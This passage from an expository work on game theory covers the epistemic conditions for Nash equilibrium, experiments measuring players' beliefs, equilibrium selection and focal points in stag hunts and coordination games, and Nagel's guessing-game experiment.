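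A story about a referee makes the players' beliefs easier to follow. The referee draws one of three envelopes and tells Rowena and Colin which it is. They each toss a fair coin to decide which side to show. The referee sees what they show and sends Matt a message that depends on the envelope and whether the two sides match. Everyone knows the following rules.

| Envelope (probability) | Sides match | Sides differ |
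|---|---|---|
| 1 (9/13) | Message B | Message A |
| 2 (3/13) | Message C | Message B |
| 3 (1/13) | Message D | Message C |

If Matt receives message B, either the envelope is 1 and the sides match, or it is 2 and the sides differ. The first case is three times as likely, so he gives a match a probability of 3/4. If he receives message C, the possible envelopes are 2 and 3, and he again gives a match a probability of 3/4. After either message, West has an expected payoff of 2.25, so he chooses it. He knows that the sides differ after message A and chooses East, and he knows that they match after message D and chooses West.

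Suppose the referee draws envelope 2 and both coins land heads, so Matt receives message C. Rowena and Colin know that he has B or C, and he has the same conjecture in either case, so they know his conjecture. Matt knows that the envelope is 2 or 3. In either case, Rowena and Colin expect him to choose West and think each other equally likely to show heads or tails, so he knows their conjectures too. Any two players have the same beliefs about the third, and the players' rationality is common knowledge because nobody ever makes a bad choice under these rules. Yet the agreed conjectures, two fair coins and West, are not an equilibrium, because Matt should choose East against two independent fair coins.

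Rowena doesn't know that Matt knows what she expects, so the conjectures are not common knowledge. As far as she can tell, he may have received message B. He would then think envelope 1 likely, and under envelope 1 she would have given East a probability of one half. Adding envelopes can extend the chain of "I know that you know" to any finite length, but the conjectures still don't form an equilibrium. The theorem also fails without a common prior. Matt could believe that the sides match three times in four while Rowena and Colin believe that they match half the time, and these beliefs could all be common knowledge.

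A common prior is a strong assumption for strangers, who may bring very different experience to a new game. Common knowledge of the conjectures may be even less likely. Polak (1999), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium, and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, noted that it also implies common knowledge of rationality, which the theorem seemed not to require, if the payoffs are common knowledge too. They usually are when an experimenter reads them out, and it is then common knowledge that the conjectures include only best replies. This does not apply to Theorem A, which requires only mutual knowledge of the conjectures.

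### Where the knowledge could come from

Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one person could know what another thinks with the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain. She knows these statistics, so she knows his conjecture about her. He may not know that she knows it, in which case his conjecture is mutual knowledge but not common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger add, "we don't want to make too much of it."

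The example meets only half of Theorem A's requirement, since the salesman would also have to know what the buyer expects of him. The buyer's knowledge comes from a record of how earlier customers behaved, so the example is closer to the evolutive route than to the eductive one. Two strangers facing a new game have no such record, and the payoff table doesn't show what each expects of the other.

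Mailath objected that assuming players know each other's conjectures is almost as strong as assuming equilibrium. The proof supports him, because only one easy step remains once the conjectures are known. Theorem A therefore leaves out the hardest part of how strangers could reason their way to equilibrium, which is how they come to know each other's conjectures. But Aumann and Brandenburger did not really offer it as an account of that reasoning. They describe their approach as recording what players do and believe, without explaining why or recommending anything.

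Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing anything about each other, like the two players in Bernheim's game who each treat the other's strategies as equally likely. The conditions also don't determine which equilibrium results, since for any equilibrium there can be players who meet them and whose conjectures are that equilibrium.

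Later theorists have weakened the conditions. Andrés Perea showed in 2007 that in a two-player game, one player's beliefs are enough to explain her own choice. If Rowena believes that Colin is rational and right about what she expects, and that he believes the same of her, then her choice is a best reply in some equilibrium, even if her beliefs are false. When she justifies a corner, she gives up the belief that Colin is right about what she expects. For games with more players, Paulo Barelli replaced the common prior in 2009 with a weaker condition on beliefs about actions. Christian Bach and Elias Tsakas showed in 2014 that the conditions need to hold only between certain pairs of players, as long as the pairs connect the group closely enough. All these versions still assume that the players' expectations are consistent with each other in some way.

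### Measuring what players know

Theorem A implies that if two players' conjectures do not form an equilibrium, at least one of its conditions must have failed. An experimenter can find out which by measuring them, as the economist Paul Healy has been doing since 2010. *Epistemic Conditions for the Failure of Nash Equilibrium* (Healy 2013) uses data from 72 people who played five one-shot games with two strategies each, without feedback. In each game, they made a choice and reported how much they valued each outcome and how likely they thought each of the opponent's choices was. They also guessed the opponent's answers to these questions and estimated the chance that the opponent was rational.

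Healy counted payoffs as mutually known if the two players' reports ranked the outcomes in the same way. He counted conjectures as known if the guesses were within ten percentage points, and rationality as known if both players were rational and each thought the other at least 75% likely to be. Only 10 of the 180 pairings met all three conditions, and 9 of these came from a game in which the same outcome was best for both players. The payoff condition held in 64% of all pairings but only 36% of those in the prisoner's dilemma. Healy concluded that people judged each other's rationality reasonably well but were "pretty bad" at guessing what the other expected. The condition on conjectures, which Mailath had objected to, therefore fared worst. Ten points is a narrow margin, though, and Healy warned that the results might partly reflect unreliable measurement. An earlier run with a more confusing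 interface had produced worse results.

*Epistemic Experiments* (Healy 2024), with a larger sample of 150 people, found a more basic failure. To measure values, Healy asked what chance of $20 for both players would be as good as, say, $15 for you and $1 for the other person. An answer of 63% gives the $15 and $1 split a value of 63 out of 100. To measure beliefs, he asked what chance of $20 would be as good as winning $20 if the opponent chose Left. He called a choice rational if it had the highest expected value given the person's own answers. In a game where both players plainly wanted the same outcome, 96.6% of choices were rational (Healy, *Online Appendix to Accompany Epistemic Experiments*), which suggests that carelessness and misunderstanding account for about 5% of answers.

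People did worse in a game that takes two rounds of deletion.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | $10, $5 | $15, $15 |
| Down | $5, $10 | $1, $1 |

In a game from *Epistemics in the Lab* (Healy, 2015), Up is better for Row whatever Column does, and all 75 Row players chose it. Column should then choose Right, but a quarter of Column players chose Left. Those players gave Up an average probability of 85%, well above the 9/19 (about 47%) beyond which Right is the better choice on money alone. All 67 Column players who reported purely selfish values stated beliefs that made Right their best reply, but 14 of them still chose Left.

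Healy suspects that they wanted to avoid any risk of getting $1. In another version, Column saw Row's choice before choosing, and 28 of 30 chose Right. So most people prefer $15 to $5 when they know what Row has done. The theorem assumes that players maximise expected payoff, but some people seem not to do this when they are uncertain what another person will do.

Healy used the prisoner's dilemma to address Weibull's complaint that experimenters don't measure preferences. About 30% of people cooperated. Of the 45 cooperators he could classify, 24 were choosing rationally, given how much they valued the other player's earnings and what they expected the other player to do. The other 21 were not, and 18 of them had reported values that made defecting better whatever the other player did. So unselfishness explains about half of the cooperation. Healy thinks the rest may come from people who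 value the act of cooperating itself. He couldn't detect this, because he asked only about amounts of money, not how the players came to earn them. Some of the choices he calls irrational may therefore be rational given values he didn't measure.

Asking players these questions could change how they play. When Healy ran the five games without the questions, Row's choices differed significantly in one game, where each player preferred a different equilibrium. In that game, 66 of the 71 Row players who answered the questions chose the action for their preferred equilibrium, compared with 19 of the 30 who were not asked. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found a similar effect in a repeated game of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, but only in the early periods, which are most like one-shot play.

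### Replying to one's own beliefs

Other experimenters have found the same gap between beliefs and choices. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 one-shot games with three strategies for each player and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, people failed to play a best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, whereas picking at random would have failed in about two thirds. The stated beliefs also reflected deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker infer that people see a game differently when predicting than when choosing. If so, even an opponent who knew someone's stated beliefs exactly would often mispredict that person's choice.

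Equilibrium predicts play much better in constant-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey Biel, 2005) reports an experiment with 80 students in London who had not studied economics or game theory. Each played ten one-shot games with three strategies per player and a total of £12 to divide, and predicted how many of the ten people in the opposite role would choose each strategy. The students chose the equilibrium strategy 80% of the time and played a best reply to their own predictions 73% of the time. Equilibrium play was no less common in games that needed more rounds of deletion. The published study, *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), reports 78% equilibrium play in constant-sum games. Across all ten of its games, players chose the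 equilibrium strategy 70.2% of the time and a best reply 67.2% of the time.

These rates are far above the 35% rate of equilibrium play that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker reported in an earlier version of their study. Rey Biel names three design differences that might explain this. His games were constant-sum, he asked for head counts instead of probabilities, and his payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds. He acknowledges that his results can't separate equilibrium reasoning from caution, because in constant-sum games the equilibrium strategy is also the one with the best guaranteed payoff.

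Results from two of his games suggest that caution matters. Neither game has any dominated strategies, so players can't reach equilibrium by deleting them. In one of the games, the equilibrium strategies pay Row £5 and Column £7 whatever the opponent does, so someone who wanted a sure amount would choose equilibrium without thinking about the opponent. People chose equilibrium strategies 73% of the time in these two games, yet their choices were best replies to their own predictions only about half the time. Much of this equilibrium play apparently did not depend on what people expected their opponents to do.

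Making people think harder doesn't close the gap between beliefs and choices. In *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) led participants through a structured deliberation before each choice, but only slightly more than half of the choices fitted the values and beliefs participants had stated. In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, Wolff and Folli (2024) list seven earlier studies with best-reply rates from 52% to 89%. The highest rate comes from games with two strategies, where choosing at random would already give 50%.

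They think the reason is uncertainty about one's own beliefs. In their model, a person draws a probability from a range of plausible values each time she needs one, so she may choose using one value and report another. In their main experiment, 55 people each picked one of four boxes and won €7 if a random earlier participant had picked a different one. Before choosing, they saw between none and all of the 360 earlier choices. Seeing more choices did not raise the best-reply rate, which stayed around 68%. The model can explain this, because evidence that contradicts what someone already thinks can make her less certain.

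In a second experiment, Wolff and Folli asked people for their probabilities twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information. The two answers often differed. This is a problem for best-reply rates and also for Theorem A, because an opponent can hardly know a player's conjecture if the player does not have a settled one.

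## Coordination games: choosing among several equilibria

Two rational players who know each other's payoffs and expectations are at an equilibrium, but many games have several, and the theorem doesn't determine which one they will reach. Hu and Kaneko leave the choice in most such games to social norms. Other theorists have tried to show that reasoning can select a single equilibrium.

### The stag hunt

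The standard example is Mailath's team, in which working hard is worthwhile only if everyone does. The payoffs below are Bruce's in a team of two, and those of his teammate Sheila are the same with the names swapped.

| | Sheila: high effort | Sheila: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Bruce: high effort | 5 | 0 |
| Bruce: low effort | 3 | 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them can catch a hare alone.

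If Bruce thinks Sheila will choose high effort with probability p, his expected payoff is 5p from high effort and 3 from low effort. High effort is his best reply if p is above 0.6. Both choosing high effort is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both choosing low effort. Neither strategy is dominated, so iterated deletion removes nothing.

Bruce can therefore work hard for nothing while Sheila takes it easy, even though neither has made an error in reasoning. This happens if he is 70% sure she will work hard and she is only 50% sure he will.

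There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player works hard with probability 0.6. Each then earns 3 on average, the same as they would get from low effort, and they make different choices 48% of the time. This equilibrium also implies, oddly, that hard work becomes more common when low effort pays more. If low effort paid 4 instead of 3, each player would have to work hard with probability 0.8 to keep the other indifferent.

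### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a theory intended to select one equilibrium in every game. If all players knew such a theory, each would know what the others would do. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, explains that Harsanyi and Selten wanted a solution that depends only on a game's mathematical structure, not on the players' history, their culture or the names of the strategies.

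The theory compares equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for every player. In the stag hunt, high effort payoff-dominates low effort, since 5 is more than 3. One equilibrium risk-dominates another if it is safer when players are unsure which one to expect. A player who abandons the high-effort equilibrium alone loses 2 (5 − 3), and a player who abandons the low-effort equilibrium alone loses 3 (3 − 0). Multiplying the two players' losses gives 4 for high effort and 9 for low effort, so low effort risk-dominates. Multiplication avoids comparing one player's payoffs with another's, because doubling all of Bruce's payoffs would double both products and leave their order unchanged. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant choice is the best response to someone equally likely to play either strategy. Here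 that is low effort, which gives 3, while high effort gives an average of 2.5.

Payoff dominance, unlike risk dominance, depends on more than the players' best replies. Suppose each player gets a bonus of 3 whenever the *other* player takes it easy. Nobody can affect their own bonus, so high effort is still the best reply exactly when p is above 0.6, and risk dominance still favours low effort. But both taking it easy now pays 6 each, so payoff dominance switches to low effort too. A player deciding on her own has no reason to treat the two games differently. Payoff dominance gives different answers because it selects the equilibrium the players would choose if they could choose together.

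For more complicated games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through the tracing procedure, a model of how players who are undecided between two equilibria might come to expect the same one. Bruce first imagines that Sheila already knows which equilibrium is the solution, and he assigns probability z to the high-effort one. He would work hard if z were above 0.6. Sheila doesn't know his z, so she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely and concludes that he will work hard with probability 0.4. He concludes the same about her.

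The players now adjust these provisional expectations. Each gives weight t to the other's current plan and the remaining weight to the provisional expectation. When t is 0, high effort is worth 5 × 0.4 = 2 and low effort is worth 3, so both plan to choose low effort. As t rises, the other's plan of low effort counts for more, and the value of high effort falls from 2 towards 0. Low effort therefore stays best until t reaches 1, where plans and expectations agree. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, note that in symmetric games like this the procedure ends at its first step, except in borderline cases.

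The adjustment can change a player's plan when the provisional expectations differ. Suppose Bruce expects Sheila to work hard with probability 0.9, and she expects it of him with probability 0.5. He starts by planning high effort (4.5 against 3), and she starts by planning low effort (2.5 against 3). As t rises, her plan makes high effort less attractive to him, and his plan makes it more attractive to her. She switches to high effort at t = 0.2, before t reaches 1/3, where he would have switched to low effort. He then has no reason to change, and both end up working hard.

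The procedure gives a definite answer from all but a few borderline starting points, but different starting points can lead to different answers. In the stag hunt, Sheila need not treat every value of z as equally likely. For that reason, van Damme and Carlsson call selection rules of this kind somewhat ad hoc.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above the tracing procedure, so their theory recommends high effort in the stag hunt, although the procedure leads to low effort. Van Damme finds their arguments for the ranking unconvincing and reports that they conceded as much in a postscript. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) proposed a replacement that does not use payoff dominance. It estimates a probability for each equilibrium from the strength of the players' incentives and selects the most probable one. According to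 *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*, Harsanyi had reconsidered the stag hunt and accepted that payoff dominance gives a player no reason to choose a particular strategy.

The demand that only mathematical structure should count has a drawback in other games. In one of Mailath's examples, an employer and a job applicant each name a high or a low wage, and the applicant gets the job only if they name the same one. The high wage gives the applicant 3 and the employer 2, the low wage gives them 2 and 3, and both get nothing if they disagree. Their positions mirror each other, so a theory that ignores everything else can't select either wage. In the only equilibrium left, each names his or her preferred wage with probability 3/5. They then agree 48% of the time and average 1.2 each, although each would get at least 2 by settling on either wage.

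van Damme closes his survey with a more general obstacle, which Henk Norde and colleagues proved in 1996. Suppose some players have committed themselves to their part of a solution. It seems reasonable to ask that the other players' parts should still solve the smaller game that remains. Norde and colleagues showed that a rule which meets this condition, always gives an answer and has a lone player maximise must accept every Nash equilibrium, and so can't select among them.

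### Slight doubt about the payoffs

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to reach a single answer using only iterated deletion. Suppose low effort pays x instead of 3, and each player sees x with a separate small error. Beforehand, the players consider a wide range of values equally likely, including some below 0 and some above 5.

If Bruce's reading is clearly above 5, low effort is best whatever Sheila does. If his reading is slightly below 5, he thinks there is about an even chance that hers is higher, in which case she is probably taking it easy. High effort is then worth about 2.5 at most, so he takes it easy too. Sheila can work this out, so both players take it easy at readings slightly below 5, and the argument repeats for lower readings until low effort is worth only 2.5. The same argument runs upward to 2.5 from readings below 0, where high effort is best whatever the other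 player does. Players therefore work hard if their reading is below 2.5 and take it easy if it is above, however small the errors are. At a reading of 3, both take it easy, as risk dominance recommends.

The players reach this result without having to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind, but it depends on what kind of doubt they have. Van Damme and Carlsson also describe hunters who each have a small, independent chance of finding a hare worth leaving the hunt for. With payoffs like Bruce's, both can keep hunting the stag unless that chance exceeds 40%. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two models depends on the situation. With more than two players, theories that agree about Bruce and Sheila can disagree. In a three-person team where low effort pays 1.75, risk dominance selects high effort, whereas doubt about the payoffs leads to low effort.

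### What stands out

The economist Thomas Schelling took a different view in 1960. When two people have to match each other's choices and all the matches are equally good, the payoffs can't help them, so they must use the names of the options. Schelling wrote that how they do this "may depend more on imagination than on logic". Kets, Kager and Sandroni (2021) quote this passage at the start of *The Value of a Coordination Game*. Schelling thought that people could study this skill systematically but could not work out beforehand, by reasoning alone, how well it works. If so, a theory based only on payoffs leaves out the information players need most.

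Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden showed in 1994 that people use labels to coordinate. Kets and colleagues report that when one of two options had a label that stood out, players earned 0.76 on average in a game that paid 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Partners therefore matched about 76% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. If partners chose independently, about 86% of them must have picked the same label.

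Labels are far less useful when the players' interests differ even slightly, as Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich reported in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). One of their games, whose instructions appear in the *Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points is Limited"*, asks players to imagine that they have been paired with a University of Chicago student and must each choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, the Sears Tower and the AT&T Building. With equal payoffs, players often coordinated on the option with the salient label. When one player earned slightly more from one match and the other player from the other, coordination broke down. In their two-option games, a difference of as little as 2% pushed matching below the 50% that random choice would have produced.

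In a 2013 study by Andrea Isoni and colleagues, players bargained by claiming valuable discs and coordinated successfully if no two of them claimed the same disc. Conflicting interests harmed coordination less in this game than in matching games.

### Two accounts of focal points

Players can easily recognise a focal point, but it is hard to justify choosing it. Sheila has a reason to choose the Sears Tower if Bruce will choose it, and he has a reason to choose it if she will, so the reasoning is circular. The two main accounts of focal points deal with this circularity differently.

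One account of coordination is the level-k model, which starts from players who don't reason strategically and has every other player make a best reply to players one step below. Asked to name any flower, a player who doesn't reason strategically may say her favourite, the iris. A slightly more sophisticated player thinks about which flower would come to most people's minds, and says rose. Someone who expects that answer also says rose, so further steps of reasoning don't change the answer. The model requires players to have similar views of what comes to people's minds, but not a shared idea of rationality.

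Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning, in which a player asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?", finds the best combination of choices for the pair, and does her part. If matching on one option pays each player 10, matching on the other pays each 1, and a mismatch pays nothing, team reasoning clearly recommends the first option. Ordinary best-reply reasoning can't single it out, because a player who expects the other to choose the second option should choose it too.

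Both accounts can explain people's success in that game, because a player who expects her partner to choose at random will also pick the 10. They predict different choices in the stag hunt. A team reasoner works hard, since 5 each is better than 3 each, but someone who expects a random choice takes it easy. The predictions also differ when an option is unusual but not prominent. Suppose that two people must match on one of three equally famous cities or an obscure village. A team reasoner picks the village because it is the only option they can single out. Someone who goes by what comes to mind ignores the village and matches about a third of the time. In experiments where prominent options are available, people often fail to use a distinct one, which favours the level-k account.

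The failure of labels when payoffs differ slightly is also hard for team reasoning to explain. As a pair, Bruce and Sheila do equally well at either skyscraper, so two team reasoners could still use the fame of the Sears Tower to break the tie. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich proposed a level-k model in which labels matter only when payoffs are equal. Suppose that the Sears Tower is slightly better for Bruce and the AT&T Building slightly better for Sheila, and that an unreflective player goes for the larger payoff. At the next level, Bruce expects Sheila at the AT&T Building and goes there, while she expects him at the Sears Tower and goes there, so they miss each other. One level higher, each expects the other to give way and goes to the building they prefer, so they miss each other again. They meet only if they are at different levels. If a share q of players are at the lower of these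 two levels and the rest are at the higher one, this happens with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never above one half. That fits the low rates of matching, but a model this simple can't explain why the size of the payoff difference mattered in the experiment.

A team reasoner's partner may not reason as a team member. Suppose each player reasons this way with probability w and otherwise takes it easy. If team reasoners work hard, the pair's expected total in the stag hunt is 6 − 6w + 10w². This is more than the 6 they would get by always taking it easy only if w is above 0.6, the same threshold that Bruce started with. Asking what "we" should do makes high effort the target, but a player still has to judge how likely the other is to ask the same question.

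### Reasoning from first impulses

Kets and colleagues combine labels and payoffs in one model. Each player starts with an impulse to choose one of the options, which may come from culture, a label or a mood. She realises that the other player has an impulse too, and that her own is some guide to it. She works out her best reply to the choice she expects the other to make on impulse, then her best reply to the reply she expects from the other, and so on until further reasoning would not change her choice. Unlike most level-k players, she can reason through any number of steps.

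An example with invented numbers shows how this works in the stag hunt. Suppose the situation favours high or low effort with equal probability, and each player's impulse matches the situation 80% of the time. The two impulses then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If Bruce has an impulse to work hard, he expects Sheila to have the same impulse and follow it with probability 0.68, which is above the 0.6 threshold, so he works hard. If his impulse is to take it easy, he expects her to work hard with probability only 0.32, so he takes it easy. Sheila reasons in the same way, so further thought changes nothing, and they match 68% of the time. If each impulse instead matches the situation only 70% of the time, the impulses agree with probability 0.58. This is just below the threshold, so both players take it easy whatever their impulses.

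Kets and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-option games of this kind, the process leads to essentially one pattern of play for any given distribution of impulses. If the payoffs strongly favour one option, everyone chooses it. Otherwise, players may follow their impulses and sometimes fail to coordinate, even though they are all rational. This fits the finding that people do better than chance but worse than they would in a pure equilibrium.

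Raising a payoff can therefore leave people worse off. Suppose a match on one option pays 10, a match on the other pays 1, and impulses still agree 68% of the time. A player with an impulse towards the worse option expects their partner to choose the better one with probability 0.32. The better option then has an expected payoff of 3.2, against 0.68 for the worse one, so everyone chooses the 10. If the 1 is raised to 9, that player compares 3.2 with 6.12 and follows the impulse. Partners now match only 68% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 10 to 6.46. It is hard to believe that people would fail so often when one option is plainly better for both, and a single step of team reasoning would prevent it. The effect is more plausible where the better option is also riskier.

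The model is compatible with Schelling's claim. Its players can reason their way to consistent expectations only because their impulses are already related and they know how closely. That relationship is a fact about the players that they could not deduce from the payoffs. Kets and colleagues are unsure whether introspection would lead to consistent expectations when the players want different equilibria, as the employer and the applicant do.

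### Stag hunts in the laboratory

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pools data from eight earlier experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts with changing partners and no chance to talk. After rescaling, the experiments covered 14 sets of payoffs, and hare, the safe choice, was risk-dominant in 11 of them. In the first round, which is closest to one-shot play, the share of players choosing stag ranged from 41% to 91% and was at least half in 12 of the 14 sets.

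First-time players were therefore more willing to take the risk than risk dominance would suggest. They were also about 27 percentage points more likely to choose stag where it was risk-dominant than where it was not. But few of these rates are high enough for players to rely on each other to choose stag. If 60% of people choose it, two partners make different choices 48% of the time. In most of the experiments, stag was the better choice only for a player who was at least two-thirds sure that the partner would choose it too, and in many of them the player had to be 80% sure.

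By the eighth round, the experiments had diverged. Nobody chose stag in two of the 14 cases, everybody did in one, and fewer than a third did in three others. More people chose stag when it required less confidence that the other player would choose it too, and this relationship was much stronger than in the first round. But neither criterion predicted the outcome well. Some sessions in which hare was risk-dominant ended with everyone choosing stag, and others with nobody choosing it. Dislike of risk could lead people to choose hare, so some experimenters paid in lottery tickets to remove this influence, with each extra point adding the same chance of winning a prize. Dal Bó and colleagues found that this made no consistent difference.

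Larger groups face a harder problem, because one person can spoil the result for everybody. In Mailath's full team, where pay depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, Bruce needs to be 60% sure that all his colleagues will work hard. If they choose independently, he has to be 88% sure of each one when he has four colleagues, and 96% sure when he has fourteen.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the first experiment on such minimum-effort games in 1990. According to Dal Bó and colleagues' summary, they and later experimenters found that play quickly settled on the lowest effort, the worst equilibrium for everyone. A few cautious players are enough to start the decline. Players who choose high effort get the worst payoff whenever someone else chooses less, and when they cut their effort in response, they give the others more reason to do the same. This is strong evidence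 about what groups learn to do, but weaker evidence about how people reason before they have seen anyone play.

### Talking first

Bruce and Sheila could avoid all this by agreeing to work hard. Mailath thinks that a small team with the payoffs in the table would make this agreement and keep it. Bruce would get 3 from taking it easy whatever Sheila did, so he would gain nothing by misleading her, and she has little reason to distrust him.

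In 1990 Aumann pointed out that this is fragile. Suppose that taking it easy while the other works hard gives a player 4 instead of 3. Both working hard is still an equilibrium, but Bruce now gains from Sheila's effort whatever he does, so she learns nothing from his promise. She also needs to be more confident in him than before, because working hard is now her best reply only if she is more than 75% sure that he will work hard too. Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point and concluded that players can't count on talk to bring about the better equilibrium unless they already regard payoff dominance as part of being rational.

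The argument shows only that a promise is no evidence of what Bruce has already decided. If he hasn't decided yet and thinks Sheila will believe him, his best reply is to keep his word. Charness (2000) found that people coordinated better when they sent their message before choosing than when they chose first.

Promises are also less reassuring when a mistake is expensive. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would accept a bet that wins you $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if that person declines. You would expect to gain only if you were more than 90% sure that the other person would accept. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

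When players prefer different equilibria, talk can instead help them agree on how to choose one. The employer and the applicant may never agree on a wage, but Mailath notes that they could agree to toss a coin for it. Each would then average 2.5, more than double the 1.2 they would get in the mixed equilibrium. Letting both sides send messages can hurt coordination here, since each may simply announce its own preference. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1989 that players in games of this kind coordinated better when only one of them could send a message.

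With three or more players, talk can also undo an agreement. In an example from van Damme, the third player can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play. Those two can then coordinate on a match that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives the two of them 3 each and the third player nothing. All three would gladly agree on 2 each. But once the third player has let the game continue, a private conversation is enough for the other two to switch to the match that gives them 3 each.

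## The guessing game: how many steps people take

Stag hunts have several equilibria, so two people who reason well may still fail to coordinate. The guessing game has only one, and players can reach it by ruling out bad choices. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average of all the numbers wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share it.

Economists also call the guessing game the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's 1936 comparison of professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Entrants picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the one whose choice came closest to the average preference. A shrewd entrant would ignore her own taste and think about what the others expect one another to choose. Keynes believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of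 this reasoning. In *Strategic Thinking*, Crawford (2024) treats the passage as the first hint of the level-k model.

### Deleting the high numbers

The target can't exceed 66.7, its value if everybody names 100. Naming 66.7 is therefore always at least as good as naming a higher number, so a player can rule out every number above 66.7 from the rules alone. If she thinks the others are rational too, she expects nobody to go above 66.7, and the highest possible target falls to 44.4. If she also thinks they expect each other to be rational, it falls to 29.6. After k rounds of this reasoning, the limit is 100 × (2/3)^k. It drops below 1 in the twelfth round and never reaches 0, but 0 is the only number that survives every round. Everyone naming 0 is also the only equilibrium, because in any other case a player with the highest number could improve her chances by naming a lower one.

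Naming 66.7 only weakly dominates naming 80, because it never does worse and sometimes does better, but both win nothing whenever someone else is closer to the target. With three or more players, no number is strictly dominated, since a player convinced that she will lose whatever she does can justify any number. Machina's game of naming the lower number had the same feature. The argument for 0 therefore requires that players also avoid weakly dominated numbers. If the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone naming 1 is an equilibrium too, since the target is then two thirds, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

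Even so, Crawford considers this argument stronger than many arguments for equilibrium. It relies on players' knowledge of each other's rationality and doesn't require them to start with the same expectations. If people can reason their way to equilibrium in any game, they should be able to do it in this one.

### When deletion closes in on one answer

This kind of reasoning leads to a single answer if repeated rounds of best replies shrink the set of possible choices to a point. In a large guessing game, a player's best reply is about two thirds of the average she expects. If she knows only that the average lies in a range 30 wide, her possible best replies lie in a range 20 wide. If a change of 1 in what players expect moves their best reply by b, each round multiplies the width of the range by the absolute value of b, so the range shrinks to a point if that value is below 1. If the winning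 fraction is 4/3 instead of 2/3, the target can be as high as 133, so every number from 0 to 100 could be a best reply and no choices can be ruled out.

In Antoine Cournot's 1838 model of competing firms, whether the firms can reason their way to equilibrium can depend on how many there are. Suppose each firm decides how much to make, and its profit per unit is 120 minus the total output of all the firms. If its rivals make Q units in total, its best reply is to make (120 − Q)/2 units.

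With two firms, neither would produce more than 60, which is the best reply to a rival that produces nothing. A firm that expects its rival to produce at most 60 will produce at least 30. Since its rival will reason the same way and produce at least 30, it will produce at most 45. The next two rounds raise the minimum to 37.5 and lower the maximum to 41.25. Each round halves the range, which narrows to the equilibrium, where both firms produce 40.

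With three firms, none would make more than 60 either, but now a firm's two rivals might make 60 each. Its best reply would then be to make nothing, so every output from 0 to 60 survives and the next round removes nothing. Common knowledge of rationality therefore doesn't lead the firms to the equilibrium of 30 each. A firm can justify making 60 if it expects the others to make nothing, as they would if they expected their rivals to make 60 each. Learning can also fail to reach the equilibrium. If all three start at 0 and keep replying to each other's last output, they jump to 60, back to 0, and so on indefinitely.

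The French economist Roger Guesnerie built a theory on this condition in the 1990s. He calls an equilibrium eductively stable if it is the only outcome left when the players' rationality and the workings of the economy are common knowledge. His main example is farmers who must plant before they know what price their crop will fetch. If they all expect the price to be 1 higher, they plant more, and the larger crop lowers the price. The equilibrium is eductively stable if this drop is less than 1, which happens when supply responds less to price than demand does. Otherwise a farmer can't rule out very high or very low prices by thinking about what the other farmers will do.

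Guesnerie also demonstrated the guessing game to his students, and Nagel (1995) mentions that she first came across it in his class. Her paper, *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reports the experiment that made the game famous.

### Nagel's experiment

In ten sessions at the University of Bonn, 166 people played in groups of 15 to 18. They sat far apart and wrote their numbers on cards. The winner of each round received 20 marks (about $13), and everyone received 5 marks for turning up. Each group played four rounds, and Nagel wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard after each one.

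The fraction was 1/2 in three sessions, 2/3 in four and 4/3 in three. Nagel wanted to know whether people start from 50, the average they would expect if others chose at random, and multiply by the fraction once, twice or more. These first-round results are pooled across sessions.

| Fraction | People | Average | Target | One step from 50 | Two steps from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 13.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
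| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 24.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 80.2 | 66.7 | 88.9 |

Nobody named 0 in the first round when the fraction was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% named a number below 10. But most people avoided dominated numbers. When the fraction was 2/3, only 10% named a number above 67.

Choices clustered around the numbers that each step of reasoning leads to. Nagel drew a band around each of these numbers. When the fraction was 2/3, for example, the band for one step was 30 to 37 and the band for two steps was 20 to 25. With fractions of 1/2 and 2/3, almost half of all choices fell in the bands for one and two steps, and few fell in the gap between them. Only 6% to 10% of people went three or more steps.

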